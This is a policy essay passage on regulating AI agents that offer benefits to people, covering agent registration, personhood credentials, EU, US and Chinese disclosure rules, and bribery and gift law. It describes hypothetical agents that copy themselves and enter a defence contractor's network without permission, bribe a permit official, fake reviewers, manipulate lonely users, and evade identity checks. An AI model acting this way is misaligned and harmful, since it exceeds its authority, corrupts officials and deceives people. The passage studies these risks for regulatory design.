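Registration would record an agent and who is responsible for it before the agent acts. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) proposes that every agent in an organisation have a permanent identifier and a designated human owner who is genuinely accountable for it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a tiered scheme by the legal scholar Kevin Werbach. The basic tier gives an agent a unique identifier, and the standard tier also records what the agent does, who deploys it, what data it can use and how autonomous it is. Deployers who register at the standard tier would get legal protections in return.

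A register of agents needs a way to decide what counts as one agent. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical homeowner whose AI assistant offers to speed up a slow internet connection. The homeowner agrees, and the assistant creates seventeen copies of itself, which work with models from other companies and end up using a defence contractor's network without permission. By the time the FBI arrives, some of the models involved no longer exist. Counting agents is hard because they can copy themselves, work in swarms, combine different models, change piece by piece and disappear within minutes, and because nobody can reliably read an AI's goals from its internal workings.

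This matters for any limit that applies to each agent separately. If a rule limited an agent to two hours of unrequested work for any one official, fifteen copies could do thirty hours between them without breaking it. Adding up the work by user would solve this without anyone having to decide whether the copies were one agent or fifteen. Arbel and colleagues call this kind of link between an AI's actions and a human "thin" identity.

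They argue that thin identity is not enough, because users often can't predict or monitor what their agents do. If a Walmart employee commits a murder, the law can punish the employee as well as Walmart. They want the law to give AI agents similar incentives. That requires "thick" identity, which sorts AIs into lasting units with consistent goals, so that a penalty falls on the unit that caused the harm.

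One proposed solution is the "A-corp", a company that identifiable people own but AIs run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued, and each of its official actions would carry a digital certificate that others could check against a public registry. The AIs in charge would need the company's money to buy computing power, so they would have good reason to avoid fines and to share control only with AIs that had the same goals.

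The registry does not exist yet, and the argument about how AIs would behave is untested. The argument also applies better to trade than to favours, because a contract without the certificate would have no legal force, but a café owner can use a parking tip that came without one. An AI that gives away cheap information also needs little money, so the threat of losing the company's assets would deter it less.

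### Proving that a user is human

A personhood credential shows that a user is a real person without showing which person. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which someone first proves to an issuer that they exist offline, for example by appearing in person or presenting a passport. The issuer gives each person at most one credential. When the person joins a website, their device proves cryptographically that they hold a valid credential not already used there. The website sees only a pseudonym, which it can't link to the person's activity elsewhere, even with the issuer's help.

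The website can limit how many accounts each credential holder opens, and if it bans someone, that person can't simply return under a new name. A credential holder could also vouch for an AI agent. The website would then know that a person was responsible for the agent, but not who that person was, and could suspend them if the agent caused harm. Adler and colleagues accept that a website sometimes needs to know exactly whom an agent works for, which will probably require a fuller system.

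### What exists in late 2026

Agents that pay through Visa's or Mastercard's programmes must already undergo checks, but official rules on registering agents are narrow or still being planned. The European Union has legislated to make providers register the high-risk AI systems listed in Annex III of its AI Act. This class, which *Law at the Speed of AI* describes as narrow, does not include an assistant that does a plumber's bookkeeping.

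According to Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026), three Chinese government bodies issued guidelines on AI agents in May 2026. An unofficial translation on Coinlive has the guidelines proposing to "explore" a registration platform that would manage agents' digital identities and record what they can do. The proposal does not require registration. Geopolitechs interprets the plan as preparation for an internet on which AI systems deal directly with one another.

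Technical standards are also unsettled. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that the standards and rules it describes may have changed by the time it is read. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes that infrastructure for detecting and remedying harmful behaviour by agents is less mature. Some personhood systems existed by 2024, including a Person Credential in British Columbia and the private project Worldcoin. But Adler and colleagues report that some governments had restricted Worldcoin's data collection, in some cases temporarily.

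### Testing the five channels

The table shows how identity rules would apply to each kind of offer if they worked as their designers intended. It covers whether the offer would go through an identity check, whether knowing who made it would stop it, and whether that knowledge would help an investigator afterwards.

| Channel | Goes through a check? | Would identity stop the offer? | Would it help tracing? |
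|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation | Usually, if it needs accounts on a platform | Often for fake followers, rarely for open endorsements | Yes, through the platform |
| Services and favours | Sometimes, at first contact | Seldom, unless exposure worries one of the parties | Yes, if somebody kept logs |
| Information | Sometimes, but one message is enough | Seldom | Yes, if a record of the tip survives |
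| Promises | Sometimes, at first contact | Sometimes, but it can also make the promise more credible | Yes |
| Emotional rapport | Usually only at sign-up | Almost never | Little, because the company is already known |

Identity rules are most effective against manufactured popularity. If a review site accepts credentials from three issuers and allows one account per credential, one person can open three accounts. An agent would therefore need help from at least 100 people to give a café 300 five-star ratings. It would have to pay them, which payment controls might detect, or persuade each of them another way. The agent that invented several people to pressure a software maintainer would have faced the same obstacle if the project had required credentials.

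Identity rules do much less about praise from an AI that is open about being an AI. Truth Terminal's followers knew it was a bot and could find out who had created it, and this seems to have been part of the appeal. Private compliments also don't need an audience of verified accounts.

For services, identity matters mainly through the fear of exposure. The official's 2% chance of getting caught might consist of a 4% chance that someone becomes suspicious and a 50% chance that investigators can then prove what happened. If an ID led them to the deployer's logs and raised the second chance to 90%, her overall risk would be 3.6%. An offer would then have to be worth more than

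1,000 + 3,600 + 50 = $4,650

The earlier package of $500 in cash and $3,000 in free work would no longer be enough. But the agent could add another $1,200 of work for about $8 of computing, at the earlier rate of $20 for $3,000 of work. The rule might do more to deter the agent's user. A property developer who expects the ID to lead investigators to his company has a reason to forbid such offers, if he knows his agent might make them.

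An AI agent can pass the café owner a tip in one message, and the owner has no reason to care who sent it. Identity rules are more useful when the tip itself is unlawful. Insider trading investigators need to know where the information came from and what the source got for it, and a verified link from the agent to its user would give them a starting point.

Investigators might be able to trace an agent even if nobody had registered it. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes using "canaries", distinctive pieces of text that an investigator places where the agent will read them. The company supplying the AI can then search its records for the canary and find the account. In the paper's tests, simple canaries worked almost perfectly when nobody was trying to evade them, and a more sophisticated kind still worked after paraphrasing. The method works only if there is a supplier with records to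 search and someone suspects the agent while it is still active.

Identity rules could make promises more tempting. The official valued an unknown agent's promise of $100,000 in five years at $4,000, partly because she thought there was only a 20% chance that it would have the money. If a verified ID showed that the agent worked for a rich property company, she might raise that to 90%, and the promise would be worth

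0.9 × 0.25 × 0.8 × 100,000 = $18,000

A permanent ID would also make it easier for the agent to build a record of delivering what it promises. Chan and colleagues count greater trust among the benefits of identity binding. That trust helps honest business, but it would reassure a dishonest official just as much.

Identity rules achieve least against emotional rapport. The widower knows which company runs his companion chatbot, and the company knows his account. He may even have proved his age and identity to open it. If the chatbot then asks him for a favour, everyone involved is already identified. The users who campaigned for GPT-4o's return also knew which product they wanted. Personhood credentials would help more against an AI posing as a person on a dating site, because the site could require a credential for every profile. Even then, Adler and colleagues point out, a person could verify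 a single profile and hand it over to an AI.

### Ways around the checks

An agent running on its owner's computer has no deployer to issue an ID or keep logs. Chan and colleagues suggest that an automated service could issue IDs to such agents, much as Let's Encrypt issues security certificates to websites. This would help owners who want IDs for their agents. But an online service could turn away agents without IDs only if it could tell that they were agents, and AI systems are increasingly able to pass the tests that websites use to distinguish software from people.

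An agent can also ask a person to pass its message on. The registration duties that Arbel and colleagues propose would not place new burdens on people acting for themselves, so someone who repeats an agent's offer in conversation would not be checked. Chan and colleagues compare the problem to adults buying alcohol for minors, since the shop checks only the buyer. Personhood credentials have a similar weakness, because people might verify accounts and then sell them to AI operators. Limits on accounts and regular renewal would make this more expensive but would not prevent it. Investigators could still question a human messenger, who may know who asked for the message to be sent.

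Arbel and colleagues expect voluntary registration to fail partly because sometimes neither side wants a check. A money launderer wants to hide where the funds came from, and a platform may prefer not to ask questions. Arbel and colleagues would therefore require agents to present credentials and businesses to verify them, with penalties such as shared liability for businesses that don't. This could work for a bank or a freelance marketplace. It is harder to see how it would work for an official who uses an assistant at home, with no business between them to check its credentials.

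Even a perfect identity check cannot establish whether an offer is proper. The plumber who depends on an agent's bookkeeping may know its maker, owner and registration number, but he will still lose the help if he refuses. People may even be less careful when they see a badge. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that websites carrying a privacy seal from the company TRUSTe were significantly less trustworthy than those without one.

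### Costs, and how the designers respond

Anyone who collects identities can lose or misuse them. A log of an agent's activity could reveal a great deal about its user, and a government could force a deployer to hand it over. Thieves could use a stolen ID to make an innocent person look guilty. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that less anonymity could expose people to harassment and discourage whistleblowers, which would be especially bad here because a colleague's report may be the best chance of catching the official. They respond that identity binding won't suit every use of agents, and that an intermediary can keep names confidential until someone with authority needs them.

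Personhood credentials protect privacy better but are less useful for tracing. If an agent approached the official through an account with such a credential, the platform could ban the holder, but neither the platform nor the issuer could use the credential to identify the holder to the police. This anonymity protects whistleblowers, but it would also protect the person who sent the agent.

Requiring credentials could also shut many people out. Adler and colleagues cite estimates that about 850 million people have no official identity document and 3.3 billion have no official digital identity for online transactions. They suggest that issuers could accept other kinds of proof, and that websites could keep basic services open to everyone and ask for credentials only for extra features. An agent could then use the basic services without a credential. They respond that honest users will choose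 to verify themselves, so people will become suspicious of accounts that don't. That suspicion may protect a careful reader of reviews, but an official who wants free work from an agent has no reason to be put off by a missing credential.

Whoever issues credentials gains power over the people who need them. A hostile government could deny credentials to dissidents, and a dishonest issuer could create false ones for its own use. Adler and colleagues recommend audits, storing as little data as possible and having several competing issuers, so that nobody depends on just one. But each extra issuer lets one person open more accounts. If the review site accepted ten issuers instead of three, an agent would need only 30 people to produce its 300 ratings.

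## What disclosure rules can reach

Disclosure rules require a company to tell people that they are dealing with an AI, or that an AI made what they are reading, and then leave the decision to them. The rules depend on people minding that an AI is involved. A permit official who wants free work has little reason to mind that an agent lacks a credential, but she might mind learning that the stranger offering to help her by email is an AI.

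### The European duty to identify an AI

The EU's AI Act imposes the broadest duty. According to the European Commission's *Article 50* page, it covers any AI system intended to interact directly with people, whatever the system's purpose. The provider, usually the company that develops the system and markets it under its own name, must design it so that people learn they are dealing with an AI by their first interaction at the latest.

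The duty has applied since 2 August 2026. A separate duty to put machine-readable marks on AI-generated text, images, audio and video applies from 2 December 2026 to systems already on the market in August, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover.

Providers need not tell people that they are dealing with an AI when this is obvious to someone reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) limit this exception to cases where there is almost no doubt. An internal assistant used by trained staff qualifies, so the provider of the official's assistant at work might never have to disclose that it is an AI. Systems that the law authorises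 for investigating crimes are also exempt, including what the Commission calls an "AI-undercover agent". Police with legal authority could therefore use such an agent to find out which officials accept offers.

For AI agents, the Commission goes beyond the wording of Article 50. It says that an agent must disclose that it is artificial and identify the person on whose behalf it is acting. If a provider cannot predict whether its agent will interact with people, the agent must identify itself wherever such interaction is reasonably likely. Conventus Law, commenting on a draft of the guidelines, noted that the word "agent" does not appear in the Act.

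Naming the person behind the agent comes close to disclosing an interest. If an agent told the official that it worked for a property developer whose application she was handling, she could guess what it wanted. But she might learn nothing useful from the name of an unfamiliar consultancy, and the agent would not have to explain what the consultancy stood to gain. The EU's Court of Justice, which makes the final decision on how to interpret the Act, could also decide that Article 50 does not require agents to name anyone.

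An agent's user can avoid the disclosure duty by having a person send the messages, because the Commission excludes those that a human has properly reviewed and sent as the main participant in the conversation. It also excludes recommender systems, so an AI that only ranks plumbers doesn't have to identify itself under this part of Article 50, although another EU law requires online platforms to explain how they rank things.

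### The European ban on manipulation

Article 5 of the AI Act goes further than disclosure and prohibits some uses of AI outright. Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator, lists four conditions for the ban on harmful manipulation, all of which must hold:

1. Someone markets an AI system, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
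3. The objective or effect is to materially distort people's behaviour.
4. This causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that lawmakers used the word "effect" to extend the ban to distortions that nobody intended. A companion chatbot that learned in training to make users feel guilty about leaving could therefore fall under the ban, but only if significant harm was likely, and a few more minutes of conversation would hardly count as significant harm.

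In the permit case, a $50 million loss to the city might well be significant harm, and DLA Piper (2025) notes that the harm may fall on someone other than the person the AI influences. The second condition is harder to meet. An agent that openly offers to do the official's tax return in exchange for her signature has not deceived her, and it has probably not manipulated her in the Act's sense, though the offer may be a crime under bribery law. An agent that promises her $100,000 without intending to pay is much closer to what the Act bans.

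Article 5 also prohibits exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. This ban does not require a manipulative technique, so it could conceivably apply to an honest offer. Suppose an agent finds a man who is behind on his rent and offers to write his housing appeal if he lets it use his identity to open accounts for a fraud. The harm could be significant, and the agent would be exploiting his poverty. A lawyer for the agent's user would reply that the offer had not distorted the man's behaviour, because accepting free help is a sensible response to being poor.

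That defence might succeed, since the *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* call for interpreting the bans narrowly. Violations carry fines of up to €35 million or, for companies, 7% of turnover if that is higher. The bans took effect in February 2025, but about a year later the Future of Privacy Forum reported that no authority had announced any action under them. *The 2026 revision of the AI Act* (Radel-Cormann, 2026) describes amendments that add prohibitions from 2 December 2026, but these concern AI-generated imagery.

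The manipulation ban also gives companies an indirect reason to disclose their systems' objectives. According to DLA Piper, the guidelines distinguish manipulation from "lawful persuasion", which can appeal to emotion as well as reason but involves explaining the system's objectives and how it works. A cautious company could have its chatbot state those objectives, but it has no duty to do so, and little reason to if the chatbot is unlikely to cause significant harm.

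### American and Chinese rules

California's 2018 bot law applies much more narrowly. It covers someone who uses a bot online to deceive a person in California, hiding that it is a bot, in order to encourage a commercial transaction or influence a vote in an election. Someone who discloses the bot is not liable. The law would not cover an agent seeking a building permit, because the agent is not selling anything and a planning committee's vote is not an election.

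California's SB 243, one of two American laws that cover companion chatbots, has been in force since January 2026. It requires a notice that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled into thinking it was human, so an adult who knowingly downloads an AI companion may never see one. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must disclose that the chatbot is an AI regardless, and by default the chatbot must repeat this and suggest a break at least every three hours. An early version of the bill would also have made operators take reasonable steps to stop companions from rewarding users at unpredictable intervals. Legislators removed that provision, which concerned the benefit itself rather than disclosure, before passing the bill.

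New York's law, in force since November 2025, applies whether or not anyone might be misled. At the start of a conversation, the operator must tell users that they are not communicating with a human, though it need not do so more than once a day. If the conversation continues, it must repeat the notice at least every three hours. A widower who talks to his companion chatbot for half an hour each evening would see about 365 notices a year, but he would not learn from them that the company profits from his subscription, or why the chatbot asked him to write to his councillor.

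China's rules on human-like interaction services took effect in July 2026. The draft that the Cyberspace Administration of China published in December 2025 covered services that imitate human personality and interact emotionally with the public. It proposed telling users that they were talking to an AI, reminding them when they showed signs of dependence, and suggesting a break after two hours. It also proposed banning false promises that seriously affect users' behaviour, and the use of "emotional traps" to induce unreasonable decisions. The final rules may differ in detail, but the two proposed bans address promises and rapport more directly than any of the American notices.

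None of these laws contains a general duty to disclose an offer, or what the AI or its owner would gain if the person accepted. Article 50 makes companies tell people that a system is reading their emotions, but the Commission says they don't have to explain why. European consumer law makes traders describe the main characteristics of what they sell, but that duty doesn't cover the offer to the permit official, who isn't buying anything.

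### Whether a label weakens influence

Early evidence suggested that disclosure could sharply reduce a chatbot's sales. Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019), in *Machines vs. Humans*, studied sales calls to more than 6,200 customers of a financial services company. The company randomly assigned customers to human salespeople or to a chatbot, which told only some of them that it was a chatbot. Without disclosure, the chatbot sold as much as proficient salespeople did, but disclosure at the start of the call cut purchases by almost 80%. Customers who knew they were talking to a machine were curt with it and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although its script was the same.

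In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) tested whether labels make AI-written messages less persuasive. They showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument about a policy question, such as whether colleges should pay student athletes. Some participants read that an AI expert had written it, some read that a human expert had, and some saw no label. The messages moved people's views by almost 10 percentage points on average. The labels made no significant difference, even though more than nine in ten participants who saw one believed it.

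Public familiarity with AI may explain part of the contrast, since six years of progress separate the two experiments. Customers could also end the sales call as soon as the machine identified itself, while people taking a paid survey had little choice but to read the argument. Disclosure may do more to stop conversations from starting than to weaken arguments that people have already read. It would then hinder an AI that approaches strangers much more than an assistant that people already use.

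Labels make a clearer difference to emotional support. Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, ran nine studies with 6,282 people. Participants described emotional situations and received AI-written replies labelled as human or AI. They rated the replies labelled as human more empathic and supportive, mainly when the replies expressed shared feeling or care. Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) reported something similar in *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact*. An AI can usefully analyse someone's problem, but many people value sympathy partly because they think the other party feels it.

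A simple calculation ties these results together. If a benefit would be worth v to someone coming from a human, a label takes away roughly

(1 − b) × h × v

where b is how sure the person already is that they are dealing with an AI, and h is the share of the value that depends on its being a human.

Suppose a woman on a dating site values a new relationship at $1,000, is only 5% sure that the other profile is an AI, and would lose 90% of the value if it were. A label would reduce the AI's influence on her by $855. The official, offered a tax return worth $3,000, might be 50% sure that she is dealing with an AI and lose only 2% of the value if she were, so a label would remove $30. The widower might value a year of conversations at $3,600 with a person and half that with an AI. A label would remove only $18 because he is already 99% sure that his companion is an AI. These numbers are invented,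 but they show how the same label can remove most of one offer's value and very little of another's.

### Reminders for people who already know

Repeating the notice might still help if people gradually forget during an absorbing conversation that they are talking to an AI. The Commission thinks periodic reminders are likely to be necessary where users may form emotional attachments, as with AI companions. It also warns of "banner blindness", in which people stop noticing a message they see all the time.

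Laestadius and Campos-Castillo (2026) argue in *Reminders that chatbots are not human are risky* that reminders could harm some of the people they are meant to protect. A lonely user may confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and won't judge. Repeatedly telling that user that nobody is there could deepen the loneliness without ending the attachment. Their argument draws on research into users of companion chatbots, not a trial of mandatory reminders, so it does not establish how often reminders cause harm. It is persuasive on the narrower point that a reminder can't correct a user who already knows the chatbot isn't human.

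A reminder that they are talking to an AI might help someone who is losing track of that fact. In the Gavalas lawsuit, however, Google said in its defence that Gemini had told the man it was an AI. If that and the complaint's allegations are both true, the disclosure did not break his bond with Gemini.

### Disclosing what the offerer wants

A notice could instead tell people what the offerer stands to gain. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested this kind of disclosure between people. Participants estimated the value of coins in a jar that they saw briefly from a distance, with advice from someone who had seen it up close. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was accurate, and others when it was high. In one group, the estimators knew that their adviser would earn more from a high estimate.

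| | Adviser paid for accuracy | Adviser paid for high estimates, not disclosed | Adviser paid for high estimates, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Average estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |

Disclosure made the advice $4 more biased. People discounted the advice too little, so their estimates rose by $1.33 and they earned less than people who didn't know about the conflict. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers may exaggerate to offset the discount they expect, and may also feel freer to mislead someone who has been warned.

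An AI could learn to exaggerate even though it has no obvious need to ease its conscience. If a developer trains a sales agent to complete sales, and customers trust its advice less after reading a disclosure notice, training will favour claims strong enough to overcome their distrust, even if nobody plans it. A regulator who tested the agent only before the notice appeared would miss the change.

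Disclosure can also pressure people to follow advice. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013) found in *The Burden of Disclosure* that people who learned of an adviser's conflict of interest trusted the advice less but felt more pressure to follow it, partly because refusing would imply that the adviser was corrupt. The pressure eased when the disclosure came from a third party or when people could decide in private. It may be weaker when the adviser is a machine, because most people worry less about a machine's feelings.

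Disclosure works better when it leads the party making the offer to give up the conflict of interest. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) found that advisers who could choose whether to have a conflict were more likely to avoid one if they would have to disclose it. A company might likewise stop its shopping assistant from trading recommendations for discounts if it had to disclose every trade publicly. A user who has sent an agent to corrupt an official would not share the company's concern for appearances.

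All these experiments concern advice, where the recipient doesn't know whether to believe a claim. In a pure inducement, the recipient knows the terms and likes them. The three neighbours in Dal Bó's voting scheme know who is paying, how much and for what, and they still vote yes, so disclosing the developer's interest to them would not save their green space.

### Testing the channels

A rule could require disclosure to someone other than the recipient, such as an employer, a regulator or the public. The table compares such disclosure with a notice telling the recipient that the offer comes from an AI.

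| Channel | Telling the recipient "this is an AI" | Telling a third party about the offer |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Little effect if the recipient can check the tip | Useful if the recipient owes something in return or the tip is secret |
| Services and favours | Less gratitude, but the work is as useful as before | Raises the risk of getting caught |
| Reputation | No effect on a recipient who wants the publicity | Lets readers discount the praise |
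| Emotional rapport | Large effect on people who thought they had met a human, little on others | Little effect, because the terms are seldom explicit |
| Promises | Could make the promise more or less believable | Creates a record before anyone pays |

A label saying that information came from an AI helps more when the recipient can't check the information himself. A café owner who hears that his street is losing its parking can look up the planning notice, so he doesn't need to know who or what told him. But if an AI recommends a share and he would have assumed the tip came from an experienced broker, the label might make him more cautious, or less cautious if he thinks AIs are good at picking shares.

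When an AI offers a service, labelling it as an AI mostly affects how much people feel they owe it. In games run by Karpus and colleagues, people were less willing to repay an AI than a person, so disclosure could weaken an agent that does favours first and relies on gratitude later. It does nothing against an agent that withholds half of the official's tax return until she signs.

When an AI system offers to improve someone's reputation, disclosure needs to reach the people who read the praise. Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires those who use AI professionally to label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. The duty does not apply if a human has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. An AI-written article praising a councillor might therefore need a label, but one that met both conditions would not. Labels would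 expose bots posing as human admirers if their operators obeyed the rule. They would do little to weaken an endorsement from a popular account such as Truth Terminal, which is already openly an AI.

The effect of a disclosure label varies most for rapport. A label could end a romance if the person believed there was a human behind the profile, but the widower already knows he is talking to an AI and would learn nothing from it. The effect on a private compliment seems to fall between these two cases. In the sycophancy experiments, people who thought the reply came from an AI rated it lower but were swayed just as much.

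How disclosure affects trust in an AI's promise depends on what the recipient believes about AI. Someone persuaded by Yudkowsky and Soares would trust the promise less, while someone who thinks AI systems will soon control enormous wealth might trust it more. If the agent must also name a rich company it works for, the promise becomes more credible, as it would under an identity rule.

### What a rule on offers would have to define

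A rule on disclosing offers would first have to define what counts as a benefit. Advertising law has a serviceable model in the FTC's endorsement guides, revised in 2023. Under the guides, endorsers should disclose a "material connection" to the advertiser that readers would not expect and that would affect how they view the endorsement. The definition includes payment, free products, personal relationships, early access, and the possibility of being paid or appearing on television, so it covers promises and favours as well as cash.

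A disclosure threshold would be harder to set, because help that costs an agent very little can be worth thousands of dollars to the recipient. A threshold based on the agent's costs would exempt most of the offers that matter. Using the recipient's gain instead would require the agent to know each person's finances. The price a human professional would charge is a workable compromise for help with tax returns, but there is no such price for companionship or praise.

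Without some limit, a regulator would receive too many notices to use. If an assistant made one reportable offer a week to each of its million users, and one in 10,000 was improper, the regulator would have to search a million notices a week to find 100 improper offers. The rule could cover only offers to people with a duty to decide impartially, such as officials, jurors and auditors. That would leave out the café owner, the widower and the volunteer who maintains software.

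The rule would also need to define when a benefit counts as connected to a request, since an agent can help someone without saying it expects anything in return. One solution is to require disclosure whenever an agent asks someone for an official decision and it, or another agent of the same user, has given that person unrequested help in the past year. This would cover some innocent help, but no one would have to prove what the agent intended.

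The term "interest" is just as awkward, because several interests may be involved. The agent's user may want the permit, the company that runs the agent may want a loyal customer, and the AI may have picked up aims in training that nobody chose. An agent can't reliably report those aims. It could report facts, such as who instructs it, who pays for it, and which of the recipient's decisions affect those parties. Even that report could omit why the permit mattered to the user, who might never have told the agent.

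The choice of audience matters most, because the official already knows about the offer. Suppose the agent's software had to notify the city's ethics office, and that this raised her chance of getting caught from 2% to 30%. An offer would have to exceed

1,000 + 30,000 + 50 = $31,050

instead of $3,050. The rule would have some effect even if only one agent in ten complied, provided that she could not tell which. Her overall risk would then be 4.8%, and she would want more than $5,850, well above the value of the earlier package of cash and free work.

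She might be able to tell, however, by accepting a small, harmless favour first and seeing whether the ethics office called. An agent careful enough to report a bribe probably wouldn't offer one, so most of the agents that approach her would be those that keep quiet. Providers could build the notice into their software so that users can't turn it off. A user who runs a modified model on his own computer could still remove it, though the official would know about the offer.

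## Rules that bind the person who receives

Recipient-side rules forbid a person to accept certain benefits, or make the benefits or the contact behind them reportable, whoever makes the offer. A rule that binds the permit official does not depend on an agent's software reporting anything, because she always knows what she has accepted. The best-known recipient-side rules are bribery laws, which legislators mostly wrote with human givers in mind, but in terms broad enough to cover much more than cash.

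These rules raise f, the expected penalty in the acceptance condition. Suppose the official would pay $900,000 to avoid prison, on top of the $100,000 in earnings she would lose. At a 2% chance of getting caught and convicted, f rises from $2,000 to $20,000, and an offer has to be worth more than

1,000 + 20,000 + 50 = $21,050

An agent could still do $21,000 worth of professional work for about $140 of computing, at the earlier rate of $20 per $3,000. But she is unlikely to have that much paperwork.

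### What counts as a benefit

The main federal statute, the U.S. Code's *Bribery of public officials and witnesses*, makes it a crime for an official to corruptly accept "anything of value" in return for being influenced in an official act. It also covers benefits that go to someone else, such as a relative. The maximum sentence is 15 years.

The law firm Willkie, citing United States v. Williams (1983), says that whether something has value depends on how the recipient sees it. In that case, Senator Harrison Williams had accepted shares with no market value in a company that was part of an FBI sting. *Public corruption*, a survey of the case law, lists other things courts have counted as having value, including vacation trips, promises of future jobs and unsecured loans arranged quickly. A free tax return would easily qualify. An endorsement or a chatbot's companionship could too, if prosecutors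 showed that the official valued it and took it in exchange for her decision.

The UK's *Bribery Act 2010* uses the phrase "financial or other advantage". The official notes to the Act leave its meaning to the common sense of whoever decides the facts, usually a jury. The United Nations Convention against Corruption requires its parties to outlaw giving their public officials an "undue advantage", and to outlaw officials' taking one. It does not define the phrase, though the UN's legislative guide says the advantage can be intangible. The convention had 187 parties by June 2020, according to the Department of Justice's *A Resource Guide to the U.S. Foreign Corrupt Practices Act* (2020).

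All three phrases are broad enough to cover every channel, so the harder part is usually proving the exchange. The federal bribery offence requires the official to receive the benefit "in return for being influenced", according to an archived Department of Justice manual, *Bribery Of Public Officials*. A lesser offence, with a maximum sentence of two years, covers gratuities, which are benefits that an official accepts "for or because of" an official act without any agreement to be influenced.

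The permit official works for a city, however, and this statute covers only people who act for the federal government or the District of Columbia. She would instead face state law and a separate federal law on organisations that receive federal money. In Snyder v. United States (2024), the Supreme Court held that the separate federal law covers bribes but not rewards for past acts. The case concerned an Indiana mayor who received $13,000 from a truck dealer after his city had bought trucks from the dealer. If an agent rewarded the official after she acted, with no earlier understanding, that federal law would therefore not cover her, though her state's law might.

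### Jobs for relatives and gifts to charity

Enforcement has extended furthest beyond cash bribes under the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA), which forbids companies and individuals from bribing foreign officials to win business. WilmerHale's *DOJ and SEC Release Second Edition of the FCPA Resource Guide* notes that the 2020 guide uses "connected hiring" cases to illustrate what counts as a thing of value.

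In 2015, the bank BNY Mellon paid $14.8 million to settle a case about internships for relatives of officials at a Middle Eastern sovereign wealth fund. In 2016, the chipmaker Qualcomm paid $7.5 million, partly over jobs for relatives of Chinese officials who were choosing between mobile technologies. Later that year, JPMorgan paid about $264 million in a case about its Asian business, which had hired about 100 interns and employees over seven years at the request of foreign officials.

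The wages in these cases went to the relatives, many of whom did real work. The officials gained a career for a relative. The permit official would gain the same benefit if a supplier hired her brother at an agent's suggestion. Payment controls would miss that arrangement, but bribery law could reach it if she agreed to sign in return.

Cases about charitable donations are rarer. Ethisphere's *Guidance on the FCPA Resource Guide from Steptoe & Johnson, LLP*, written when the guide was new, identified only one FCPA action that arose solely from charitable giving. In 2004, the drug company Schering-Plough settled a case about donations of roughly $76,000 that its Polish subsidiary had made to a foundation for restoring castles. The foundation's president also ran a regional health fund that influenced which drugs hospitals bought. His only gain may have been a more successful charity, which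 is close to a benefit in reputation.

These cases show how enforcers interpret the law, but they are settlements, which carry less authority than court rulings. The penalties also fell on the givers. The FCPA does not make it a crime for a foreign official to accept a bribe. Congress filled that gap in 2023 with a separate law, which it amended in 2024.

### An offer can be a crime even if nobody pays

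A corrupt offer or promise is an offence under the FCPA even if the official never receives the bribe. In one case in the Department of Justice's guide, a New York property broker promised a middleman a $2.5 million bribe to pass to an official at a sovereign wealth fund, and paid $500,000 of it in advance. The middleman had no connection with the official and kept the money, but a court still convicted the broker.

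The federal statute also covers an official who "agrees to receive" something. According to a summary from the Office of Justice Programs, prosecutors need not show that the official did what she had promised. A federal official who agrees to sign in return for $100,000 in five years commits the offence on the day she agrees, even if the agent never has any money.

This makes promises one of the easier channels for bribery law to reach, if someone learns of the agreement. It also means that Dal Bó's voting scheme would be a crime if the voters were members of a planning committee, even though the briber never has to pay the largest bribes.

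### Gift rules and market prices

Gift rules apply without proof of an exchange. US federal employees generally may not accept gifts given because of their position, or gifts from anyone who seeks action from their agency or has business with it. The rules define a gift as a favour, discount, loan or "other item having monetary value", and expressly include services. Employees may accept non-cash gifts worth up to $20 per occasion and $50 a year in total from the same source.

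The limits apply to the market price of the gift, not what the giver spent. Tax work worth $3,000 would therefore exceed the limit even if the agent used only $20 of computing to do it. An employee who accepted the work would break the rule even if the agent attached no condition and never mentioned a permit. Gift rules therefore cover the unconditional favours that are hardest to reach with bribery law.

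However, these rules cover only benefits that have a market price, so they don't cover praise or companionship. A private report on which streets will lose their parking might have a price, because consultants sell such reports, but a single tip in conversation is harder to value. The rules also exclude benefits that are available to the public. An official's use of the same free chatbot as everyone else doesn't count as a gift, even if it gives her hours of help that an accountant would have charged for.

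### Who is covered

Most of these rules apply to people with a duty to someone else. The US federal bribery statute treats jurors as public officials and has separate offences for witnesses. Federal election law forbids accepting payment for a vote, and "payment" generally means something with monetary value. Many states punish employees who secretly take benefits to act against their employer's interests.

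The UK law is wider. Its general offences apply in business as well as in government, according to Chambers' *Anti-Corruption 2026* (2026). They concern the improper performance of a function that people expect someone to carry out in good faith, impartially or in a position of trust. These functions include activities carried out on behalf of a group of people, so the law might cover a volunteer who approves bad code for an open-source project in return for a favour.

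Few other recipients would break any such rule. The café owner may act on a parking tip, and the widower may write to his councillor because his chatbot asked him to. Dal Bó's three neighbours may sell their land for any reason. A person who accepts a benefit to help with a fraud or a theft can still be guilty of that crime, but they would be guilty of it for helping even if they had received nothing.

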